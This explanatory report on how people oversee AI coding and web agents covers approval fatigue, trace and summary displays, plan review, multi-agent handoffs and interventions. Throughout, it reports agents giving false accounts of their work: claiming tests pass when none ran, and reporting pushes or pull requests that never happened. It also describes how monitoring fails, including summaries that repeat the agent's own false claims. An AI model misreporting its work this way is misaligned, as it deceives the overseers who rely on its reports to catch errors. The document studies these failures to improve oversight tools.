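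Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, choosing mostly hard cases. He marked 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the ambiguous ones. Actions that score above a threshold go to a human reviewer, and the others run immediately. A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

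| Reviews before attention slips (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. Her average reliability under the formula is about 65% over 80 reviews and about 48% over 125. She might catch some danger by reviewing the extra 45 actions, but she would be less able to catch it in the other 80.

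Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and he presents the result as a reason to run a study with people. The result also depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. If C were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire, and escalating everything would catch every dangerous action. The curve also doesn't allow the reviewer to recover, even after a break.

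The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also doubtful. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. When reviewers miss that much while fresh, finding out why matters more than finding the best share of actions to escalate.

Whether an action is dangerous is a matter of judgement. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, and the labels agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A human overseer who approves an action that someone else would have stopped may have read it carefully and disagreed.

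### Pilots giving consent under time pressure

Psychologists tested management by consent on airline pilots long before coding agents existed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The pilots had to decide whether to approve the actions proposed by the flight deck's automated systems.

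Every descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to notice. In some descents the clearance itself made no sense. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other descents the clearance was fine, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried it out in an unwanted way.

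The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and most often missed those where it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Someone who monitors a system by checking that the expected actions happen has no reason to look for extra ones. If the engineer approves a command to rename the price column and the same command also converts the prices to cents, she will check the new name, find it correct and miss the conversion.

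Habit can't explain much of this. Each pilot flew only eight descents, and all eight contained a conflict, so there was no long run of harmless requests to make them complacent. An overseer with a queue of waiting agents is under time pressure starting with her first request, and she could fail in the same way before she gets tired.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots' high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did their low trust in the automation. Like the developers who knew about security incidents, these pilots had reasons for caution but didn't detect more problems because of them.

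Olson adds in *Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots who can't properly assess what a machine is doing will probably either accept it blindly or interfere when it is right. Needless interference also takes time. In one simulator study, automatic loading of clearances made pilots less aware of their altitude. They were less likely to notice that an instruction to descend would make the aircraft climb, and when it climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly. A second approver may not help much, because crew members who understand the situation in the same way tend to miss the same errors.

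### Clinicians and repeated alerts

Medical software provides a much larger record of people answering prompts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and mid-2013. The easiest way for a clinician to carry on working is to ignore the alert, much as the easiest way for the engineer is to approve the command.

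The study compared two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive so much information that they can't pick out what is relevant. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it. The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance was also about 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference. For the engineer, this suggests that 20 requests in one job could be worse than the same 20 spread over several jobs.

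Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation to six newly introduced reminders and found only one that peaked early and then declined. It was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the paper cites an earlier study in which the response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

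The decline that Anthropic found within a session is consistent with the absence of a steady decline over months. Ancker and colleagues used monthly acceptance rates, which wouldn't show attention falling each afternoon and recovering overnight. If approval fatigue works this way, it depends on how many requests arrive between breaks, and a curve like Turan's would have to restart each morning.

The base-rate problem is worse here. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and nobody in the study checked which of the rest they were right to dismiss. Many dismissals are appropriate because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks. A drop in the override rate is also hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Since people nearly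 always override irrelevant alerts, removing them would have lowered the rate even if the pharmacists read the remaining alerts exactly as before.

Timing also affects whether people read an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Repetition matters too, because the clinician has already answered the alert. In Ancker and colleagues' study, when clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later ones for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Similarly, when an agent asks an engineer for the twentieth time whether it may run the same tests, she has already decided, and she can answer fastest without reading the request.

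## How much detail overseers need

An overseer can't carefully read hundreds of separate commands, but she could check a plan before the work starts or a summary when it ends. Both save time by leaving out detail, so she can catch a mistake only if the details that would reveal it are included.

### One error in four views

Suppose the refunds worker in the payment job has to change the refund code and then run the refund tests. It changes the code, but it only searches the test files for the word "refund" and never runs them. It then reports that all tests pass.

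Real agents have reported work they didn't do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done. In one case the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had not run any tests. The only commands in its log were text searches of the test files.

The engineer could review the refunds worker's 25 tool calls in four ways:

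| View | What the engineer reads | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every tool call, its result and the worker's reasoning | 1,500 | 6 minutes |
| Step list | One line per tool call, such as "Checked refund tests" | 250 | 1 minute |
| Plan | The intended steps, ending with "Run the refund tests" | 50 | 12 seconds |
| Final summary | "Refund code updated. All tests pass", with a few details | 25 | 6 seconds |

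The word counts are assumptions, and the reading times are calculated at 250 words a minute. Reading all four workers' raw traces would take 24 minutes, and their final summaries 24 seconds.

Only the raw trace is sure to contain the information she needs, but no line in it states that the tests didn't run, so she has to notice that they are missing from a long record. Whether the step list reveals the mistake depends on its wording. "Searched test files for 'refund'" would reveal it, while "Checked refund tests" would hide it. The plan can't reveal the mistake because the worker wrote it beforehand. The final summary contains a false claim, and comparing it with the plan would only reassure her, because the two match.

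The plan is still useful because it shows the overseer that there should have been a test run. She can then search the raw trace for the test command and find out within seconds whether it ran. Most of the six minutes goes to reading without knowing what to look for.

### Long traces and missed errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots taken along the way.

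In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three jobs to do at the same time. After the participants had checked and corrected the agent as they saw fit, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

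In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

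Most participants found the trace long, repetitive or hard to return to after doing something else, but length doesn't explain all the errors. In the failed attempt to order pizza, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the trace was wrong. In another case, a participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

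### Shorter displays and false confidence

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" display gave the answer in short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They always had access to the full trace.

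| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website and looked up the prices, as a person would have, but it looks the same if the agent then read the wrong price. The specification display made participants think about what the answer had to satisfy, but several found it hard to connect with what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often. The ranking of the displays is tentative because each display had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and the specification questions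 may have been easier. The times also include thinking aloud and typing.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the full trace alone with a display that added the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

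Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried a different way of shortening the trace. In 96 records of agents working on the web, they marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. The records averaged 12 steps, of which only about 3 were needed. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages behind an answer, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, an agent was asked to find cheap apartments in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, and the user could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

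Fourteen people each checked four of an agent's answers with HANSEL and another four with an ordinary display, and had five minutes per answer. The ordinary display showed the agent's answer, links to its sources and a list of its steps. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer each time. The table's first two columns of results come from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and the last two from Zhang and colleagues.

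| Measure | Full trace | Trace with specification | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 73% | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| Correct responses when the agent was wrong | 54% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Average time (seconds) | 233 | 221 | 168 | 130 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The times reported for HANSEL cover only the tasks that people answered correctly, but the difference in time was about the same across all tasks. HANSEL had statistically significant effects on speed and confidence but not on accuracy. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 with the ordinary display.

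The specification didn't help people find more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages that imply participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose only because participants had wrongly rejected two correct answers with the trace alone. They found errors faster with the specification, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but a difference that size could be due to chance in such a small study.

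The change in confidence is more worrying. With the trace alone, people who accepted an answer gave an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when they might be mistaken. With the specification, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so they felt about as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. This matters because a reviewer who feels unsure can look further or ask a colleague. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is the only effect in the study whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

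One likely cause is that the researchers filled in the specification from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The engineer reviewing the refunds worker would have seen "Refund tests pass" with a tick beside it. Shortening a trace in this way repeats the agent's mistake and makes it look as though someone has checked it. HANSEL avoids part of this problem by taking people to the web pages themselves, but a model still chooses the pages. It missed about one in seven of the pages marked as evidence, and it can't show a page that the agent should have opened but didn't.

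Overseers can treat missing evidence as a warning. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum and answered from the model's general knowledge rather than from any page. HANSEL would have no evidence to display for that answer, which an overseer would notice more easily than a gap in a long trace.

Both experiments may understate the benefits of a good display, since participants could use a browser and many repeated the agent's work. Few people would do that every day, because it defeats the purpose of having an agent. But a larger body of research gives reasons to doubt those benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of tutoring decisions in which extra explanations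 slowed people down without making their decisions more accurate.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, but the gap could also arise if users gave both the same attention.

Suppose users would refuse any single action 3% of the time, and a plan describes 16 actions. If the objections are independent of each other, the chance of at least one objection is

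1 − 0.97^16 = 39%

Anthropic doesn't publish the length of the plans, and objections in real plans probably cluster. Still, the calculation shows that the thirteenfold difference could arise without any difference in care.

People also have preferences about plans. In the first Magentic-UI study, seven of the 12 participants added preferences at the planning stage, and some changed their goals once they saw what the agent had found. A user may reject a good plan because it made her realise she wants something else. She is likely to have few preferences about a request to run the tests, and most such requests are safe. She also sees a plan while she is still thinking about the task, whereas many permission requests arrive after she has moved on to something else.

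Anthropic's figures can't separate these explanations, because the company doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved. The figures do show that people use plans to steer the work, but not whether people also catch errors in them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

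Even a careful review of the plan covers only what the agent proposes to do. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had departed from its plan, so a departure wasn't a sign of trouble in itself. Agents often find something in the code that makes the original plan unsuitable. But an engineer who approves the step "Run the refund tests" can't be sure that the tests will run.

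### What agents leave out of their reports

When a coding agent finishes a task, the summary it writes is often the only account of the work that the developer reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked these summaries against logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The software that runs the agent records the logs, so the agent can't reword them.

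The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers gave a language model each report and asked it to infer which types of action the agent had taken. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and most omissions are harmless. But reports may also omit what a reader needs for checking. Nobody has measured what share of a coding agent's actions are evidence. If it were a quarter, as Zhang and colleagues found for web agents, 59 actions would include about 15 pieces of evidence, while a typical report refers to about three actions. The amount omitted is also a poor warning sign, because reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where developers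 later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". These matter most to the reader and are the hardest to confirm from a log. Besides the tests that never ran, the researchers found an agent that reported pushing its changes to a shared server when the log contained no such command. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only looked at existing files and test results.

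Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards the plan when the agent has done something else. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and executing, and calculated

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute. It reads twice and then writes, but reports that it wrote and executed. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive repair value means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

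Repair averaged close to zero but rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that agents that abandon their plans tend to write reports that resemble those plans.

Part of that correlation is built into the formulas. If the agent follows its plan exactly, the log contains every planned step in order, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, whatever its report says. The categories are also coarse. A text search run from the command line can count as executing, just as a test run does, so the refunds worker's false claim might not register. The individual cases are better evidence that reports can be false, but they don't show how often this happens.

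Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had another model check the claims that their fixed rules couldn't match to the log, and then checked 99 of the results by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims as supported by the log, and the human checker accepted 36%. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A different model or prompt might do better, but an overseer who relied on this one would have accepted many unsupported claims.

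They suggest that review software link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any claim that has no such action. The refunds worker's summary might then read "All tests pass (no test run found)". This would take the engineer about a second longer to read and would direct her to the part of the trace she needs.

### What overseers choose to read

Even when tools provide a detailed record, people often don't read it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or read less of it because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

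At the same time, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. Few people want to read everything an agent does, but when a customer reports a wrong refund, the engineer needs to find out which agent changed the code and why. A tool that uses the same view for routine review and for investigating problems will probably do one of them badly, because routine review needs a short display and an investigation needs a complete, searchable log.

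Among respondents, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. The researchers warn that people tend to overrate their own understanding. In the interviews, where people could explain themselves at more length, almost half described partial understanding or none. Several felt sure only about what they could see, such as the changes to a file. Agents can start sub-agents to do part of their work, and one interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what these sub-agents are doing or which instructions they are using.

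### When no single log shows the decision

With several agents, the engineer could read every log and still not find where a decision was made. Suppose the refunds worker sends its false "All tests pass" to the orchestrator. The tests worker has tested the checkout page but not refunds, because the refunds worker was going to test those. The orchestrator receives four reports of success and releases the new payment software. The refunds worker's log shows a search and a careless report, the tests worker's a sensible division of labour, and the orchestrator's a reasonable release. Together the agents released untested refund code, but none of them considered whether to do that, so the decision isn't in any log.

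Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility. Among the controls they recommend is a handoff schema, a standard form that accompanies whatever one agent passes to another. It states the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context in terms that a person can read. For the refunds worker, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Refunds worker |
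| Receiver | Orchestrator |
| Task | Update the refund code and test it |
| Result | Code updated, all tests pass |
| Test run in the log | None |

The last line applies the idea of linking claims to evidence, though it isn't among the fields that Reid and colleagues list. It helps only if software fills it in from the log. If the refunds worker filled in the whole form, it would probably repeat its false claim there, and the orchestrator and the engineer would both still have the wrong information.

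Reid and colleagues also recommend an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and a line connects two agents when one uses something the other produced. In the earlier example of the price column, the graph would show that the refunds worker last read the column before the database worker converted it to cents. The engineer wouldn't have to compare two traces to find this, and a program could flag it. Without a graph, she has to guess which logs belong together, and the number of possible pairs grows from 6 with four workers to 8,515 with 131.

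*Transect* (2026) describes a prototype that builds such a graph from file records. In one run, 131 separately logged sessions shared files. The software found 922 cases of a session using a file that another had written, 346 of them between two agents that had each received delegated work. The graph shows the order of events in the logs but not how much time passed, and a line doesn't prove that an agent acted on what it read. With 922 records, an overseer would also need a way to filter the graph to avoid reading a long list.

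Many multi-agent systems don't record enough to give overseers a good view of how the agents interact. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, found that these methods cover each agent's actions in detail but capture interactions between agents less consistently. Companies would therefore have to change what they log before they could show overseers more of those interactions.

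Reid and colleagues give no measurements of how much handoff schemas or interaction graphs help. The closest evidence is in *DiLLS*, by Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), who first interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems. The developers described the effort of connecting related actions that appeared far apart in the logs. For instance, a failed action might not matter if another agent made up for it later. One developer often had to work out by hand whether the agents had followed their plan, because the logs didn't record this.

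DiLLS divides the record of the agents' work into three layers. The top layer summarises the overall plan and how the agents carried it out, the middle layer shows the actions within each part of the plan and their results, and the bottom layer contains the detailed logs. Twelve developers used it to diagnose a faulty system. They found more potential errors than with a version that had only the detailed logs, and they reported lower mental workload. So summaries can help people find errors when people can also see the details behind them.

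However, these developers knew that the system had failed, and their only task was to find the cause. The engineer in the payment job has four reports of success and no particular reason to open the lower layers. Sheng and colleagues also designed the tool for systems in which a central orchestrator directs the other agents. It may work less well when agents deal with each other directly, as in the search for the nonexistent contact list, because there is no central plan to organise the record around.

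## When overseers interrupt agents or take decisions back

When the engineer notices a problem while the agents are working, she can stop an agent, correct it, override one of its decisions, or withdraw its authority to make decisions of that kind. Each order takes only a moment to give, but some delay the job much more than others.

### What each intervention costs

| Intervention | Example | Effect on the length of the job |
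|---|---|---|
| Stop | She halts the refunds worker | Saves the rest of a bad run, but may waste the work already done |
| Correct | She tells the refunds worker that prices are now in cents | Adds a short pause if the correction works |
| Override | She tells the database worker to keep prices in dollars | Adds one decision, plus changes to any work that relied on the old one |
| Withdraw delegation | She makes the database worker ask before every database change | Adds a wait to every later decision of that kind |

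Suppose the refunds worker needs 10 minutes to change the refund code, and after 6 minutes the engineer sees that it is treating prices as dollars. If she lets it finish, spends a minute writing new instructions and has it start again, the code is ready after 21 minutes. If she stops it immediately, spends the same minute on instructions and restarts it, the code is ready after 17 minutes. If she pauses it for a minute to tell it that prices are in cents, and it continues from where it was, the code is ready after 11 minutes.

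A correction doesn't always work. If she needs 2 more minutes to see that the worker is still using dollars, and then restarts it, the job takes 20 minutes, 3 more than with an immediate restart. With these numbers, trying a correction first is faster on average if it works more than a third of the time.

An override requires more rework when more work already relies on the decision. If the engineer tells the database worker to keep dollars a few seconds after it chose cents, only one command has to change. Ten minutes later, the checkout worker may have written all its code for cents. If she forgets to tell the checkout worker, her override creates the same kind of mismatch that caused the $2,000 refunds.

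Taking decisions back from an agent can cause the most delay in a long job, because the agent has to wait for an answer each time. If each request takes 90 seconds and a bad decision takes an hour to repair, taking decisions back saves time only if the engineer prevents a bad decision in more than 2.5% of requests. If the agent gets 4% of these decisions wrong and she would get 2% wrong, the job becomes slower, although the change may still be worthwhile if the mistakes are harmful. The other agents also wait longer, because the new requests join the same queue. In the earlier example with 20 agents, asking twice as often raised the average time to get an answer from 3.8 minutes to 10.

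### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

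Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one at the approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user manages by exception, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but it probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If the growth in fully auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% were the only cause of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt a constant 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

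The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic published the data on February 18, 2026, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The Decoder made less of the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign of active monitoring, but an interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted the turns that needed it.

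Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code, and 7% from people who had enough help to continue alone. Among the causes Anthropic lists, people corrected the agent much more often than they took over its work.

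Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops) and sometimes to request approval or confirmation (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it. The engineer with several agents could therefore spend more time answering these questions than on the interventions she starts herself.

Among Anthropic staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with more experienced users interrupting more often, because that rate is measured per turn rather than per session and compares users by experience rather than over time. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help, that people had learned to give it better instructions, or that they were paying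 less attention. The higher success rate makes inattention less likely to be the main cause, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents that such rules would slow down, and nearly all its evidence on interruptions comes from software, which people can test before releasing. It acknowledges that the shift from approving each action to monitoring may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

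The study also predates Anthropic's switch to auto mode on several plans. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, which pushed new users towards approving each action. Many new users now start without most of those prompts.

### What makes developers step in

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning. When developers did look, they skimmed it. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or an unusual number of conversation turns.

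The people Pu and colleagues interviewed watched their agents more often than the developers in the earlier study did. The two studies asked about somewhat different things, since someone can glance at the screen to see whether an agent has stopped without reading its reasoning. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, which the researchers suggest made monitoring less necessary.

A long run is a reasonable warning sign that an agent is stuck in a loop or has lost track of its task. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". But hard tasks also take a long time, and some mistakes shorten a run. The refunds worker that skips its tests finishes early, so an engineer who checks only slow agents would miss it.

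Some developers had also stopped trying to correct agents mid-run. One said that giving the agent the right context didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting is faster if fewer than a third of corrections succeed, as in the refunds example, or if a failed correction takes a long time to notice.

Correcting an agent after it has finished can be slow too. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. If a full review takes 5 minutes, three rounds of fixes add 15 minutes of the developer's time, even if each fix takes the agent only seconds.

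These developers often took decisions back before the agent started, by telling it which of several approaches to use or by splitting the job so that it had fewer choices to make. One developer wrote the central piece of code themselves when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem. Making a decision this early takes the overseer time, but no agent has to redo work because of it.

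The study had only 17 participants, and 12 of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers caution that the findings may not apply to longer and more complex tasks. When agents run for hours, an engineer has more reason to check on them and loses more progress by restarting them.

### Commands that arrive too early

An overseer can also make things worse by giving a sensible command at the wrong moment. Researchers who study robot swarms (large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours) use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where leaving the swarm alone for a while before giving a command produces a better result than giving it at once.

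Suppose a swarm has split in two to pass an obstacle, and the operator wants it to form a line. If she gives the command after 10 seconds, while the groups are apart, the robots need 60 seconds to find each other and line up, so they finish at 70 seconds. If she waits until 30 seconds, when the groups have rejoined on their own, they need only 25 seconds and finish at 55. In general, if C(t) is the time the swarm needs to settle after a command at time t, it finishes at

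t + C(t)

and waiting helps whenever a later t makes this total smaller.

*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, explains that finding the best moment to give a swarm a command requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at different times. In practice, it suggests estimating the benefit of waiting from the time since the last command, how closely the swarm is keeping to the right direction, and how well it is holding together.

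The survey also discusses neglect tolerance, or how a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it. A robot with low neglect tolerance needs frequent attention. But an operator who responds by sending a swarm a new command before it has settled from the last one may keep it from settling at all.

Something similar could happen with coding agents. Suppose the refunds worker is renaming a function in eight files and has changed four when the engineer sees the tests failing. The tests fail because the other four files still use the old name, and they would pass in another minute. If she interrupts, she may leave the code half changed and spend several minutes investigating the failures. If she also tells the tests worker to fix them, that worker may undo the first four changes.

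The comparison has limits because the engineer can't calculate how a language model will finish a task the way researchers can calculate how a simulated swarm will settle. She also shouldn't wait if the next action is hard to reverse, since money may leave the shop's account while she waits a minute for things to settle. Unless the agent is about to do damage, a natural time to interrupt is between steps, when the code works and the agent hasn't started something new.

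### Does more information lead to more overrides?

People who see more of a system's reasoning seem likely to override it more often, because they find more to disagree with. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found some evidence of this in a field experiment at a fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

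The employees accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret and performed better with it. Interviews with 14 people at the company, 10 of whom made these decisions, suggested this was because employees made up a story about what had gone wrong in the simple model's calculation when it recommended something surprising, and then corrected for it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* reports that overruling the simple model led to more products running out, fewer sales and lower revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well.

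The experiment can't show that the explanation alone caused the overrides, because employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, and some may have accepted its recommendations for that reason. Nor does the result mean that people overseeing agents should see less, since an engineer who can't follow a recommendation may accept a bad one as readily as a good one.

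In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how managers at the clothing retailer Zara set prices in seven clearance sales. Software recommended prices that would maximise revenue, and the manager responsible for each country could override them. A 2008 pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the 2010 rollout, managers ignored the recommendations too often. Many kept to their old habits of watching how fast stock was selling and merging price categories so they had fewer prices to set.

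In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price managers had to set was associated with a 6.8% increase in the probability of an override and, when they did override, a 22.6% larger departure from the recommendation. Managers of franchised stores instead showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set. So a heavier workload can lead people either to take decisions back, perhaps because a familiar rule of thumb is less work than considering each recommendation, or to leave more to the software.

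Zara then showed the managers the expected revenue that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. Adding a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret led franchise managers to override fewer recommendations, and the share they followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%.

The difference may be that the simple model at the fashion company encouraged employees to redo the reasoning, while the revenue figure at Zara helped managers compare the results of their own price with those of the recommended one. Seeing the refunds worker's reasoning might lead the engineer to rewrite a good calculation because she would have done it differently. If she instead saw how much the customer received in a $20 test refund, she would know whether she needed to intervene.

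Neither study involved agents that were waiting for an answer, so neither measured what overrides do to decision latency.

### Who decides when the overseer is busy

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out a theory of when superiors override their subordinates. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A well-informed superior uses her formal authority to override. One who has too much to do knows less about each decision and usually accepts what her subordinate proposes, so she keeps her formal authority but gives up much of her real authority.

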